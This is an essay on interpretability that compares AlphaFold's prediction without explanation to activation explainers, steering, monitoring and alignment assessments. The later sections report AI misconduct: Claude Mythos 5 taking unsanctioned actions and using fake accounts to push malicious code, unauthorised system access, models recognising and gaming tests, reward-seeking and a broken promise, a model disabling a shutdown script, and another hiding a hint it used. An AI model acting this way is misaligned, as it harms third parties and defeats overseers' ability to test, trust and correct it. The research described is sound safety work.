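AlphaFold has fewer than 100 million weights, so it is at least 1,800 times shorter than the list. But it also needs alignments, and one of the databases it searches covers 2.2 billion sequences. Even at only 100 letters each, those sequences total 220 billion letters, which cancels most of the saving. A force field is shorter still, because it consists of a formula and its constants and needs no related sequences.

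AlphaFold needs far less computing than a physical simulation of folding, so calling it "better-reduced" is fair if the term refers to the work of getting an answer, but not if it refers to the length of the description. Either way, AlphaFold mostly describes folded structures, but a reduced description of folding would have to include some of the steps, energies or rates.

The philosopher Eric Winsberg questions the assumption behind this kind of comparison, arguing that science need not seek simple theories. His argument is worth taking seriously for protein folding, because the relation between sequence and structure depends on many small energies that nearly cancel. The compact theory that Chen and colleagues hope for may not exist.

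However, giving up simplicity makes a theory harder to test. Kubelka and colleagues could rule out the mechanism proposed for HP35 with a single mutation because the proposal could be stated in one sentence. A theory spread over millions of numbers could be true, but people would have trouble finding a single experiment that could disprove it.

### Which disagreements are about facts

Evidence could help resolve several of these disputes. If researchers extracted a rule from AlphaFold's weights, stated it in terms of residues and forces, and used it to predict something new, such as which mutation would slow HP35's folding, that would be good evidence that AlphaFold contains a principle of folding. To check whether untested structures are as reliable as their confidence scores suggest, experimenters could draw proteins at random from AlphaFold's database and measure as many as possible, including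 ones they would not normally study. Whether a short theory of protein structure exists is also a factual question, although failing to find one would not show that none exists.

Other disputes would remain even if everyone agreed on every experimental result and on what AlphaFold and its users can do, because writers mean different things by "understanding". Kieval and Westerblad count knowing how to build a reliable predictor as understanding. Beisbart reserves "explanatory understanding" for people who can state an explanation and reason with it, but accepts that networks can improve "objectual understanding", a grasp of how the parts of a subject are connected. Beisbart acknowledges that whether networks provide understanding depends on what that phrase means. Similarly, people could agree that there is something to know and still disagree about whether science can know it when no scientist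 does.

Winsberg's challenge concerns what scientists should aim for, so it belongs in neither group. Someone could accept that no simple theory of folding is in sight, agree on what "understanding" means, and still think biologists should keep looking for such a theory.

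## Networks trained to predict and describe other networks

The closest counterpart to AlphaFold in interpretability is a network trained to answer questions about a language model, which is the kind of network behind chatbots. A language model splits text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and predicts one token at a time. Each layer computes a list of several thousand numbers, called activations, for every token. The network that answers questions, called an activation explainer, takes some of these lists and a question such as "What is the assistant's tone?" and writes an answer in English.

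The parallel with AlphaFold is weakest in the training data. AlphaFold was trained on the Protein Data Bank, but nobody has an archive of activations paired with correct descriptions. Researchers have to train explainers on substitutes for those descriptions, and many of the explainers' mistakes seem to come from the substitutes chosen.

### Scoring explanations of single neurons

An early approach avoided the need for correct answers. Bills, Cammarata and colleagues (2023), in *Language models can explain neurons in language models*, used OpenAI's GPT-4 to explain the neurons of GPT-2, a much smaller model. (A neuron is a single unit that produces one activation per token.) The method has three steps:

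1. Show GPT-4 some text with the neuron's activity at each token, and ask for a short explanation of what the neuron responds to.
2. Give GPT-4 only that explanation and some text, and have it predict the neuron's activity at each token.
3. Score the explanation by how closely the predicted activity matches the real activity.

The method tests each explanation against the neuron's own behaviour, so nobody needs to know the right explanation beforehand. But OpenAI acknowledged when it announced the work that the vast majority of the explanations scored badly and that humans still wrote better ones. *Rigorously Assessing Natural Language Explanations of Neurons* (2023) then tested the method's highest-confidence explanations and found high error rates even among those.

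### LatentQA

In 2024 Alexander Pan, Lijie Chen and Jacob Steinhardt introduced LatentQA, which trains a language model to answer questions about activations. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a review, describes each training example as a set of activations, a question and an answer. To make one, researchers instruct a second model to, for example, act like a pirate, and record its activations during a conversation. They then ask the model being trained about the second model's personality. They know the correct answer because they know the instruction. A commercial language model wrote the instructions, questions and answers.

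This easily produces correct answers, but they describe what the researchers put into the prompt. The researchers have to assume that the recorded activations contain that information. The review also lists generalisation as an open problem, meaning how well the explainer handles activations and questions unlike those in its training.

### Activation Oracles

Karvonen, Chua and colleagues (2025), in *Activation Oracles*, set out to build a more general explainer from a wider mix of training data. Their oracle is a copy of the model under study with a small set of extra trainable weights. Its input is a question, the number of the layer that the activations come from, and a row of placeholder tokens. At each placeholder, the program adds one recorded list of activations to the oracle's own:

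new activations = h + |h| × v / |v|

Here h is the oracle's list at that placeholder, v is the recorded list, and |h| and |v| are their lengths as vectors. If |h| is 50 and |v| is 200, the program shrinks v to a quarter of its length before adding it. The program therefore adds activations from any layer at the same strength.

The training target is the correct answer to the question, token by token. About a million examples came from three sources:

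| Training set | Typical question | Source of the correct answer |
|---|---|---|
| LatentQA conversations | What is the assistant's tone? | The instruction in the prompt |
| Seven existing classification sets | Is this statement true? | Labels already attached to the text |
| Context prediction | Which tokens come just before or after these? | The text itself |

About 600,000 of the examples were for context prediction, because they can be made from any text. None of the three sets takes its correct answers from an analysis of what the activations do.

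Karvonen and colleagues tested the oracles on models that other researchers had fine-tuned (trained further) to hide something. The oracles had been trained only on activations from the original versions. In the Taboo test, 20 models each gave hints about a secret word without stating it. The oracle named the word 21% of the time, compared with 4% for the best earlier method that reads a model's internals. In another test, models secretly followed an instruction written in code, and the oracle identified it 59% of the time, compared with 52%. Simpler methods need no activations. One starts a message with words like "The secret is..." and lets the model finish it. The oracles matched or beat the best of these simpler methods on two of the three secret-keeping tests.

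Another test used models fine-tuned to give bad advice on one subject, such as finance. The oracle received the difference between the fine-tuned and original models' activations, and an auditing program used its answers to guess what had changed. The guesses scored 2 out of 5 on average, about the same as with an earlier specialised method. A score of 2 means the guess identified the subject of the bad advice.

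Karvonen and colleagues also fine-tuned models on invented biographies of 100 people. They recorded a model's activations while it processed only a person's name, then asked the oracle for that person's favourite food and other details. For the three openly available models, the oracles answered correctly about 14% of the time, compared with 5% for untrained copies. The oracle for Anthropic's Claude Haiku 3.5 answered correctly 35% of the time. The oracles can therefore extract some information that is not in the text. However, the fine-tuned models answered correctly more than 80% of the time when asked directly, so asking the model works better than using an oracle unless the model conceals what it has learned.

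Karvonen and colleagues acknowledge that the oracles often guess wrong and answer even when their confidence is low. They describe the method as trading mechanistic understanding for a simpler question-and-answer interface.

### Predictive Concept Decoders

An oracle doesn't show which activations led to its answer. In *Predictive Concept Decoders*, Huang, Choi and colleagues (2025) try to show this by forcing the information through a narrow bottleneck. In their system, from the research organisation Transluce, an encoder reads activations from Meta's language model Llama 3.1 8B and describes each token with 16 concepts from a dictionary of 32,768. A decoder, which starts as a copy of Llama, receives only these concepts and the question, and writes the answer.

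The encoder resembles the first half of a sparse autoencoder, but instead of helping to reconstruct the activations, its concepts have to help the decoder predict text that Llama has not yet read. Huang and colleagues cut web pages into passages of 48 tokens. Llama reads the first 32, the encoder converts the activations for the second 16 into concepts, and the decoder predicts the last 16. Training reduces the penalty

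penalty = −Σ log p(next token | concepts, last-segment tokens so far)

where p is the probability that the decoder gave to the token that actually came next. A probability of 0.5 costs 0.69 and a probability of 0.1 costs 2.30. The correct answers are simply the rest of each page, so they are free and almost unlimited.

In a second stage, the team froze the encoder and trained the decoder on questions about what Llama assumes about a user, such as whether the user is married. To get the correct answers from Llama's behaviour, researchers had asked it several questions about each conversation and kept only the conversations in which its responses consistently fitted one assumption. Such consistent behaviour is better evidence about the model than an instruction in the prompt, although it could still have other causes. The team trained the decoder on 78 attributes and tested it on two others,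 age and gender. With enough training, it did about as well as a LatentQA-style decoder that received all the activations.

Three further tests used situations missing from the training data:

- Jailbreaks, which are prompts that trick a model into giving dangerous instructions. When the prompt disguised the request as part of a dream, the decoder recognised the harmful subject 50% of the time. The LatentQA-style decoder and direct questions to Llama all scored below 30%. On a more complicated jailbreak, removing the bottleneck more than tripled the score, so the concepts had left out useful information.
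- Secret hints. Llama received a "top-secret shortcut" containing the answer to a question about prime numbers. Asked afterwards whether it had used a shortcut, it usually invented a clever calculation. The new decoder revealed the hint most often with the bottleneck removed, and the LatentQA-style decoder came a close second.
- Injected concepts. The team added a direction for a concept, such as oceans, to Llama's activations while it read the message "Hi." The new decoder named the concept much more often than either the LatentQA-style decoder or Llama itself.

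The third test is the most convincing because "Hi." contains no clue to the answer. In the second test, another language model could have found the hint by reading the prompt.

### Why a bottleneck might help to explain

For a passage of 16 tokens, the raw input from one layer of Llama is 16 × 4,096 = 65,536 numbers. The bottleneck passes on 256 active concepts, 16 per token. The encoder doesn't receive the question, so it has to pass on information that is useful for many questions instead of choosing concepts to suit one answer. The team then used a method derived from Bills and colleagues' to give every concept a short description. When the decoder produces a surprising answer, a person can check which concepts were active.

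Huang and colleagues tried this with 50 harmful requests that Llama refused. Llama's stated reason was usually the user's safety, but the decoder's output referred to legal liability about half the time. In 48 of the 50 cases, one of the most active concepts had a description that included legal contexts and responsibility. The team treats this as independent support for the decoder's output because the descriptions did not come from the decoder. The support is weak, though, because the same description also includes full stops, so the concept might be active in much ordinary text. A topic can also be present in a model's activations without causing its refusal.

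There is better evidence for another example, in which Llama often ranks 9.11 above 9.9. The decoder mentioned dates and times in about 30% of its answers about this mistake, and concepts related to dates were among the most active in over 90% of cases. Earlier researchers had corrected the mistake by suppressing neurons related to dates, which shows that dates contribute to it. The bottleneck helps a researcher decide which such experiments to try.

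The bottleneck also has limits as an explanation. The decoder is a full language model, and nobody can see how it gets from concepts to an answer. Some descriptions are odd. When Llama assumed a user was male, for example, the relevant concepts included the names Jeff and Luis. Ordinary sparse autoencoders found more directly relevant concepts in the injection test, and Huang and colleagues accept that these autoencoders may still be the best source of readable concepts.

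### Answers that come from the text

A correct answer does not show that an explainer used anything in the activations beyond the text that produced them. *Do Activation Verbalization Methods Convey Privileged Information?* (Li, Ceballos Arroyo and colleagues, 2025) repeated a standard test in which the model reads about, for example, a country, and the explainer has to name its currency. A LatentQA-style explainer for a Llama model and an ordinary copy of Llama that received the text and the question but no activations were each right 64% of the time on average.

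Li and colleagues then trained a network to reconstruct the original text from activations. Answers based on the reconstructed text were about as accurate as the explainer's on most of the six kinds of question. An explainer could therefore pass the test by reconstructing the text and answering with general information from its own training.

To rule this out, they fine-tuned a model on invented people with invented countries, foods and sports. The LatentQA-style explainer scored zero on every question about them. They also tried the reverse, teaching the facts to the explainer but not to the model under study. A faithful explainer should have scored zero, but this one was right 12–45% of the time, depending on the question. The lowest figures could be luck, since each question had few possible answers, but the higher ones suggest it was reporting its own knowledge as the other model's. Karvonen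 and colleagues' explainer, which had more varied training, scored 14% on a similar test. This suggests that varied training helps, although their invented people had real foods and sports, which are easier to guess.

### Plausible but false answers

Jakkli, Rajamanoharan and Nanda (2026), in *Current activation oracles are hard to use*, tried the published oracles on a model's step-by-step reasoning. Some answers had the right general idea but the wrong subject. When the model was working on arrangements of plates, the oracle's answer described arrangements of the letters in "BANANA". For a puzzle about ice cubes in a frying pan, the answer was about eggs laid by two hens. Many other answers were too vague to be wrong, such as that the model was uncertain about its calculation. In one set of problems, 49.4% of the answers were vague or generic.

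They also tested whether the oracle could detect when a model lacked information it needed. They gave the model either a complete problem or one missing a key fact, such as the dimensions of a swimming pool. The oracle received activations from a short, neutral stretch of the model's reasoning. In a third condition, the researchers kept the incomplete problem but inserted exactly the same words as in the complete version.

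| Problem | Words at the tested point | Oracle reported missing information |
|---|---|---|
| Complete | Model's own | 59% |
| Incomplete | Model's own | 78% |
| Incomplete | Copied from the complete version | 57% |

When the words were the same, the oracle gave the same verdict in 53 of 54 cases, even though the model had processed different problems. It never correctly identified what was missing. This suggests that it relied mainly on the words, but the activations for a phrase like "That means we only need to" may contain little information about the missing fact, in which case no explainer could have found it.

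In *Building Better Activation Oracles*, Bauer, De Schamphelaere and colleagues (2026) trace part of the problem to the training answers. LatentQA asks for details of a complicated prompt, and when the activations don't contain those details, training rewards the oracle for guessing. To replace these questions, a second language model splits a piece of the original model's reasoning in two and writes a question about the later part. The answer should be hard to infer from the earlier text but might be present in the activations at that point. This solves the problem only partially, because the second model only judges that the activations might contain the answer.

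The new questions improved the oracles' performance more than any other single change. Together with other changes, such as reading five layers at once, they raised the team's overall benchmark score from 0.244 to 0.435, where zero means chance. The new oracles were less vague and invented fewer details, but Bauer and colleagues say both problems are still frequent. One remedy is to ask the same question ten times and keep an answer only if it comes up at least eight times. In the Taboo test, this raised accuracy from 46.6% to 94.3% but left only 19.4% of cases with an answer.

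Bauer and colleagues also argue that some earlier tests underestimated the oracles. In a test for sycophancy, where a model changes its answer to please the user, the original oracle was right only half the time because it nearly always answered "No". But it gave "Yes" a higher probability in the sycophantic cases, and its AUROC was 0.83. A bias toward "No" probably doesn't fully explain Jakkli and colleagues' poor result on sycophancy, because they also reported an AUROC of only about 0.55–0.60. The two teams used different tests. A simple classifier that Jakkli and colleagues trained on the same activations reached 0.77, but that figure is probably too high because they tested the classifier on its training examples.

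### Predicting a model from its inputs and outputs

Researchers can avoid the shortage of correct answers by asking only about behaviour. In *Looking Inward*, Binder, Chua and colleagues (2024) trained language models to predict their own responses to hypothetical prompts. For example, a model might predict whether its continuation of a number sequence would be even or odd. The researchers found the correct answer by running the model on the prompt, so they could make as many examples as they liked. They used 30,000 to train each model. GPT-4o's accuracy at predicting itself rose from 32.6% to 49.4% on kinds of prompt it had not trained on.

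Binder and colleagues then trained GPT-4o to predict Llama 70B's behaviour from examples. GPT-4o had no access to Llama's weights or activations, so it could learn only from inputs and outputs. Llama, trained on the same number and mix of examples, predicted its own behaviour 17 percentage points more accurately, although GPT-4o is generally the stronger model. Binder and colleagues suggest that Llama may internally compute the answer it would give and then work out whether that answer is, say, even. If so, the 17 points roughly measure how much access to the computation itself improves prediction, even without a separate network that reads activations.

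Other experiments compare activations with text more directly. In one test by Jakkli and colleagues, the oracle chose the correct explanation for a change in a model's reasoning from four options 66% of the time. A language model given the same few words as text scored 47%, but the test had only 15 questions. Bauer and colleagues prompted the original oracle for an open-ended explanation of why a model was about to change course. It scored 2.10 out of 5 with activations from the last 50 tokens, beating a language model that could read all the text, but only 1.26 with activations from the last token alone.

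Binder and colleagues' method worked only for simple properties of short outputs. Models could not predict properties of longer outputs, such as stories, and even for some short outputs, GPT-4o did no better than always guessing the most common answer. The predictions also come without reasons.

### Training without labelled answers

Anthropic's researchers found a way to train on activations without writing questions or answers. Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026), in *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, use two copies of the model under study. The first turns a list of activations into a few short paragraphs of English, and the second tries to reconstruct the activations from those paragraphs alone. Training rewards both for accurate reconstruction, which they measure as

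fraction explained = 1 − (average squared error / average squared error when always guessing the mean)

A score of 0 means that the text was no help, and 1 means perfect reconstruction. Their trained systems reached 0.6–0.8.

Researchers used the descriptions to investigate why an early version of Claude Opus 4.6 sometimes replied in Russian to English prompts. The descriptions suggested that the model represented the user as a native Russian speaker well before it replied, which led the researchers to faulty training data in which someone had translated the prompts into English but not the responses. They also edited descriptions to test whether the content mattered. While Claude was writing a rhyming couplet, they changed a description's references from a rabbit to a mouse, converted the old and new text back into activations, and steered the model with the difference. Claude changed its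 rhyme to match about half the time.

But the descriptions contain many false statements about the text Claude has just read, and the rate of false statements stayed roughly the same throughout training. General themes were more often right than specific details. For instance, a passage about Korean historical records led to a description that cited a particular chronicle the passage did not mention. Statements that recurred across neighbouring tokens were more likely to be true. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues can check statements about the text but have no such check for statements about what the model is computing.

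The descriptions can be false even when the reconstruction is accurate. The first copy initially produced nonsense, so the team started its training with summaries that Claude wrote by imagining what a language model would be "thinking about" at a given point in a text. *How robust are natural language autoencoders* (2026) repeated the procedure on a smaller model, Qwen2.5-7B, but started from only implausible statements. The resulting system reconstructed activations almost as well as the ordinary one, even though 99.3% of its statements were implausible.

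This is possible because each statement only has to stand for the same thing for both copies. If the first copy always described tax law as sailing, the second could learn to reconstruct activations about tax law from sentences about boats. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues checked for hidden codes by paraphrasing the descriptions and translating them into French, which hardly affected reconstruction. That check would catch a code that depends on exact wording, but it would miss this one, because a French sentence about boats would still stand for tax law. Their method therefore still depends on someone's guesses about what activations mean, but only at the start.

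## Whether interpretability can settle for prediction

Biologists use AlphaFold's structures without knowing why proteins fold into them. Some AI researchers think interpretability should likewise build tools that predict or change what a language model does, and stop aiming for a full account of how it works. Others think safety requires such an account. Few people on either side want to ignore a network's internals altogether. They disagree about how much of the mechanism people need to understand, which depends on what they will use that knowledge for.

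### The case for settling

In AI Frontiers' *The Misguided Quest for Mechanistic AI Interpretability* (2025), Dan Hendrycks and Laura Hiscott argue that large networks are complex systems, whose behaviour comes from countless weak interactions. Meteorologists forecast the weather without tracing molecules, and Hendrycks and Hiscott think AI researchers should likewise study high-level patterns. Size is a further problem. An advanced model's weights fill at least a terabyte, whereas an explanation that a person can hold in mind might fill a kilobyte. That means compressing the weights by a factor of

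10¹² / 10³ = 1 billion

If a short explanation were possible, they suggest, engineers might not have needed such a large model. A short explanation would also leave out unusual cases, which are often the dangerous ones.

The compression argument is weaker when someone wants to know one thing about a model, not everything. A comment under *The limited upside of interpretability*, a 2022 essay that is also sceptical, gives the example of the chess program AlphaZero. Nobody can predict its moves without running it, but someone who knew roughly how it worked could predict that it would win. There might also be a short answer to the question of whether a model checks if it is being tested.

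Hendrycks and Hiscott also think the mechanistic programme has a poor record. Saliency maps, for example, highlight the parts of an image that supposedly drove a network's decision. In 2020 researchers found that setting some of the network's layers to random values barely changed the maps. Hendrycks and Hiscott prefer representation engineering, which finds patterns of activity across many neurons that correspond to a trait such as honesty, then strengthens or weakens them. Lu and colleagues did something similar when they steered a folding network's helices toward positive or negative charge.

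Some researchers who once pursued the mechanistic programme have changed their minds. Neel Nanda, who runs Google DeepMind's interpretability team, had hoped to reverse-engineer models completely but had moved away from that goal by July 2025, when the podcaster Rob Wiblin recorded an interview with him. In December 2025 the team explained its new approach in *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability*. The team doesn't rule out complete reverse-engineering but considers it far out of reach, and now judges methods by proxy tasks, measurable tasks that stand in for a real safety goal.

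In the team's main example, Anthropic found before releasing Claude Sonnet 4.5 that the model's rate of misbehaviour in existing tests had dropped to 0%, but the model had also become better at recognising tests. When researchers subtracted a direction associated with this recognition from the model's activations, the rate rose to about 8%. They didn't need to know how the model recognised a test. Nanda (2025) adds in *Our Pivot To Pragmatic Interpretability* that this simple steering worked better than more complex methods. The steering only partly removed the problem, so the true rate may not be 8%. The example also counts against relying on behaviour alone, because the behavioural tests had been misleading.

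A 2026 reply, *The pragmatic interpretability trap*, objects that when interpretability has to compete with simpler methods on a metric, the research that improves the metric survives, whether or not it improves anyone's understanding. That is a real risk, but a proxy task can also test understanding. The DeepMind team describes one in which researchers trained a hidden goal into a model and other researchers, who didn't know the goal, tried to find it.

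Hendrycks does not seem to have softened. A comment under the DeepMind post, evidently by him, calls the team's change of direction "entirely foreseeable".

### The case for explanation

Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, took the opposing view in *The Urgency of Interpretability* (April 2025), arguing that people who don't understand a model's internal mechanisms can't reliably predict harmful behaviour or rule it out. Deception is the hardest case, because a deceptive model would behave well when questioned. He compares questioning it to asking people whether they are terrorists. Jailbreaks raise a similar problem, since developers can discover them only by trying prompts. He also says that networks making predictions about DNA and proteins have found patterns that often give people little biological insight.

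Amodei wants a "brain scan" that would probably reveal a wide range of problems in a model, and expected one within five to ten years. Anthropic also aimed for interpretability to reliably detect most model problems by 2027. A scan could detect a problem without explaining it. Hendrycks and Hiscott point out that a medical MRI shows which areas of a brain are active but cannot trace a thought neuron by neuron. Amodei's goal is therefore closer to theirs than the titles of the two essays suggest.

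The philosophers Kästner and Crook, in *Explaining AI Through Mechanistic Interpretability*, make a stronger case for mechanisms. They argue that nobody can test every input, so people need to know how a system's parts work together in order to anticipate what it will do with new ones. A language model with a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens has

50,000¹⁰ ≈ 10⁴⁷

possible prompts of just ten tokens, which is close to the number of shapes in the textbook version of Levinthal's paradox. As with the paradox, the count exaggerates the difficulty. Most of those prompts are gibberish, and a model tends to treat similar prompts similarly. But testers still have to guess which prompts are similar in the ways that matter.

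Kästner and Crook's example is CLIP, a network that matches images with text. When researchers stuck a label reading "phone" on an apple, CLIP classified the apple as a phone. Researchers who looked inside the network found neurons that respond to both pictures and written words, which explains the mistake and predicts similar ones. Kästner and Crook say ordinary reliability tests would not have revealed the problem. A tester who happened to try a label would have found it, but the explanation also covers labels that nobody has tried.

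Ayonrinde and Jaburi (2025), in *A Mathematical Philosophy of Explanations in Mechanistic Interpretability*, distinguish two standards for explanations of a network. An explanation is behaviourally faithful if it gives the same outputs as the network. It is explanatorily faithful if its intermediate steps match the network's as well. The difference can matter even for simple programs. Suppose two programs add up the whole numbers from 1 to n, on a machine that cannot store any number above 100:

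- Program A adds the numbers one at a time.
- Program B calculates n × (n + 1) and then halves it.

The programs give the same answers for every n from 1 to 9. At n = 10, program A correctly gives 55, but program B fails because it has to store 10 × 11 = 110. The first nine tests would not show which program was running, but anyone who knew program B's steps could predict the failure. Ayonrinde and Jaburi compare a prediction without an explanation to an oracle's prophecy, which people can trust only for reasons outside the prophecy itself, such as the oracle's record.

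### How networks differ from proteins

AlphaFold was worth building partly because the alternatives are slow and expensive. Chemists can measure a structure or, for a few small proteins, simulate folding on a supercomputer. By contrast, anyone with access to a language model can run it to get its answer to a prompt. There is little reason to predict that answer with a second network unless running the first could do harm. The important unknown is how the model will behave on inputs nobody has tried. The essay on interpretability's limited upside argues that the most efficient way to predict a complex agent is to run it in its exact environment, but researchers can't do that for situations they haven't thought of. AlphaFold's record is a reason for caution, because it predicts typical proteins well but usually misses the second structure of a fold-switching protein.

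Biologists can also check predicted structures against measured ones, but interpretability researchers have no agreed way to measure a model's reasons for an answer. They therefore have to train activation explainers on substitutes for those measurements.

Models might react to being tested, a problem CASP's organisers don't have with proteins. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body, tested Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 by asking it to retrieve protected data from a simulated network. The testers had deliberately left internet access on. According to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026), the model took unsanctioned actions that affected real people and organisations in 9 of the 43 runs. XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026) reports that it used fake accounts to press a real developer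 to approve malicious code. Newer models behaved better, but Anthropic and AISI disagree about whether the cause was improved training or awareness of being tested.

Networks are much easier to explain than proteins in that researchers can intervene on them precisely. They can change a single activation by an exact amount and repeat the run as often as they like, whereas chemists who replace a residue may change its size, charge and flexibility all at once. Ayonrinde and Jaburi compare this access to that of a physicist who can measure and move every atom at will. Protein scientists might have had a mechanistic theory much sooner with that kind of access.

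But AI models keep changing. HP35 is the same molecule it was decades ago, and AlphaFold 2 learned from structures that biologists had collected in the Protein Data Bank over nearly fifty years. In February 2026 Anthropic published a risk report whose section on automated research, later reviewed by the independent evaluator METR (2026), covered Claude Opus 4.6 and less capable models. By August the company was assessing Mythos 5. If researchers need months to work out a model's mechanism, few people may still be using that model when they finish. Predictive tools need updating too, but developers can largely automate that. Still, some mechanistic findings may carry over to new models, since three different folding networks store pair information in similar ways.

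### How much a clean test record shows

If researchers can't explain a model, they can at least test it many times. Suppose it fails in a fraction p of its uses, and each test is an independent random sample of those uses. Then

chance of no failures in n tests = (1 − p)ⁿ

Setting this chance to 5% gives the highest failure rate that is still plausible at the usual 95% confidence level:

p ≈ −ln(0.05) / n ≈ 3 / n

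| Tests without a failure | Highest plausible failure rate | Failures per million uses at that rate |
|---|---|---|
| 300 | 1% | 10,000 |
| 3,000 | 0.1% | 1,000 |
| 3 million | 0.0001% | 1 |

A model that passes 3,000 tests without failing could still fail 1,000 times a day if it is used a million times a day. To show that it fails less than once in a million uses, testers need about 3 million tests without a failure.

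The calculation holds only if the tests resemble real use. Suppose one use in 10,000 involves a situation that the testers never thought of, and the model fails in half of those cases. The true failure rate is

0.5 / 10,000 = 50 per million

but 3 million clean tests without that situation would suggest a rate of at most 1 per million. If the testers knew about the situation, ten tests of it would almost certainly be enough to reveal the problem, since the chance of passing all ten is 0.5¹⁰, or about 0.1%. An explanation of the model could tell them where to test. So could an earlier accident, or a good guess. People looking for jailbreaks make matters worse, because they search for the rare inputs on purpose.

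Anthropic's own records show how much the situation matters. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) describes a search of roughly 481 million transcripts for cases where Claude models had gained unauthorised access to real systems. The search found four serious incidents, or about one per 120 million transcripts, all in cybersecurity tests built by the same outside partner. Claude had been told that it was in a simulation without internet access, but a configuration mistake had connected it to the internet. In AISI's separate tests of Mythos 5, the model took unsanctioned actions in 21% of runs. The two rates cover different models and different kinds of misconduct, so they aren't directly comparable. Still, an average over hundreds of millions of mostly unrelated transcripts would have been a very poor guide to what happened in AISI's tests.

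### Similar behaviour with different aims

More tests of the same kind may not help if two models behave identically in all of them for different reasons. In *Measuring Reward-Seeking by Instilling Contrastive Beliefs*, Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026) studied models that may have learned to do whatever they believe their grader rewards. In reinforcement learning, a grader (often another program) scores a model's outputs, and training makes high-scoring behaviour more common. As long as the grader rewards proper work, such a model can look the same as one that has learned to do the task properly, as its developers want.

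The team from Apollo Research and OpenAI separated them by changing what the models believed:

1. Make two copies of a model.
2. Train the first copy on invented articles and textbooks, written as though graders preferred one style of code and users or developers preferred another.
3. Train the second copy on matching documents with the preferences reversed.
4. Give both copies the same coding tasks and compare how often they use the first style.

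The result is a single number:

grader gap = rate when the grader prefers the style − rate when the grader opposes it

If the first copy uses the style in 80% of its programs and the second in 30%, the gap is 50 percentage points in the grader's favour. A model that followed neither party's preferences would have a gap of zero, and one that followed the users' preferences would have a negative gap. Reversing the preferences matters because training on documents about a style could make that style more common regardless of who prefers it, for example because the documents mention it.

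Højmark and colleagues applied the method to versions of OpenAI's o3 saved at different stages of a training run that included no safety training. The gap tended to grow as training went on. They then tested honesty instead of coding style. In one test, the model had to promise a supervisor not to use a restricted tool, then found that it couldn't finish the task without it. What the model believed the grader rewarded affected whether it kept its promise far more in the late version than in the early one.

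The method also worked on models whose tendencies the researchers already knew. In a model that Redwood Research had trained to exploit flaws in its grading, the average gap was 86 points, versus 33 in the original model. Højmark and colleagues also trained three models to flatter one party each, and the method identified the right party for all three on short Python tasks, one of four kinds of coding test. These checks make the results for o3 fairly convincing, although nobody knows the right answer for o3.

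Ordinary tests would probably have missed this difference, but the researchers found it without understanding the model's circuits. They changed one suspected cause and watched the behaviour, much as Kubelka's group tested a proposed folding mechanism in HP35 by replacing one phenylalanine. The experiment showed what the behaviour depends on, though not how the weights produce it. For many safety questions, learning what a behaviour depends on is a more realistic goal than working out its full mechanism.

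### What METR found lacking

Anthropic's *Risk Report* (August 2026) shows how a developer argues for a model's safety without fully explaining the model. The company claims, among other things, that severe, pervasive misalignment that nobody has noticed is "very unlikely". (A misaligned model pursues aims that its developers did not intend.) It bases this claim on its experience with earlier models and with adversarially designed training, the details of how it trained the current models, and its tests of their alignment.

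Several modest arguments can add up to a strong one if they are unlikely to fail for the same reason. These arguments are not fully independent, because if models recognise tests and behave better in them, both the current tests and the experience with earlier models are less reassuring. Anthropic acknowledges that models may recognise tests more often than it believes.

In October, METR researchers Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) examined this part of the report in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*. They agreed, as a best guess, that the risk of catastrophic harm from misalignment was low, mainly because the models' capabilities were limited and less because of the safeguards and alignment training. They called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and were not confident that its methods would detect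 a higher risk. Examples missing from the public version also led them to think that Anthropic's monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested.

Jurkovic and colleagues describe their review as relatively lightweight. They worked only from Anthropic's internal report, so they assessed the argument without examining the models. Anthropic could have vetoed or redacted the review, but made no redactions. The result suggests that Anthropic was still some way from its goal of reliably detecting most model problems by 2027.

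### Explanations can fail on new inputs too

A complete and correct account of a model's mechanism would give more assurance than any number of tests, but nobody has one for a large language model. Partial accounts, like predictions, have sometimes failed when the inputs changed. Hendrycks and Hiscott describe a neuron in the language model BERT that seemed to respond to one kind of sentence. On a different data set, it responded most strongly to other kinds. In 2023 DeepMind researchers spent months identifying the parts of Chinchilla, a model with 70 billion parameters, that handled one task. Those parts did worse when the researchers slightly changed the task's format, so other parts of the model must also have been involved.

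The DeepMind team was similarly disappointed with sparse autoencoders. They expected classifiers built from a few interpretable features to work better on unfamiliar data than ordinary classifiers. This turned out to be mostly false, so an explanation that people can read does not necessarily generalise.

Ayonrinde and Jaburi include this limit in their definition of a faithful explanation, which is faithful to a model "over some data distribution", meaning a particular range of inputs. An explanation could match every intermediate step on those inputs and still be wrong about others. They also say that mechanistic interpretability depends on the unproven conjecture that people can understand the algorithms in networks that generalise well. The network that predicted orbits without learning Newton's law is a reason to doubt this conjecture, since there may sometimes be no neat algorithm to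 find.

Incomplete explanations are least useful for rare harms. Wiblin's introduction to the Nanda interview suggests that picking up 90% of a model's concepts 90% of the time would help people to "muddle through". On a simple reading, that finds

0.9 × 0.9 = 81%

of the concepts, so about a fifth remain hidden. A behaviour that appears once in a million uses could easily depend on that fifth. For common behaviour, 81% might be plenty.

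### Which purposes need an explanation

Monitoring a model in use mostly requires prediction. An alarm has to go off often enough when something is wrong, and rarely enough otherwise that people still pay attention. Anthropic first ran a simple scan of 481 million transcripts for signs of internet access, such as web addresses, which flagged 9.2 million for Claude to review. An earlier, smaller search had missed one of the four incidents because it overlooked a set of transcripts that also had internet access, a mistake that a better theory of neural networks would not have fixed. But developers should be wary of training a model to avoid setting off the alarm. Højmark and colleagues warn that such training may change only what the model believes its graders reward.

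Debugging requires a cause, but a simple one is often enough. The DeepMind team investigated why Gemini 2.5 Pro sometimes disabled a script that would have shut it down before it finished a set of maths problems. This looked like self-preservation. After reading the model's written reasoning, the researchers suspected that it was confused because it could not both finish the problems and allow the shutdown. When they changed the prompt to say that shutdown took priority, the model always complied. They had predicted the effect of a specific change and confirmed it without examining the model's activations.

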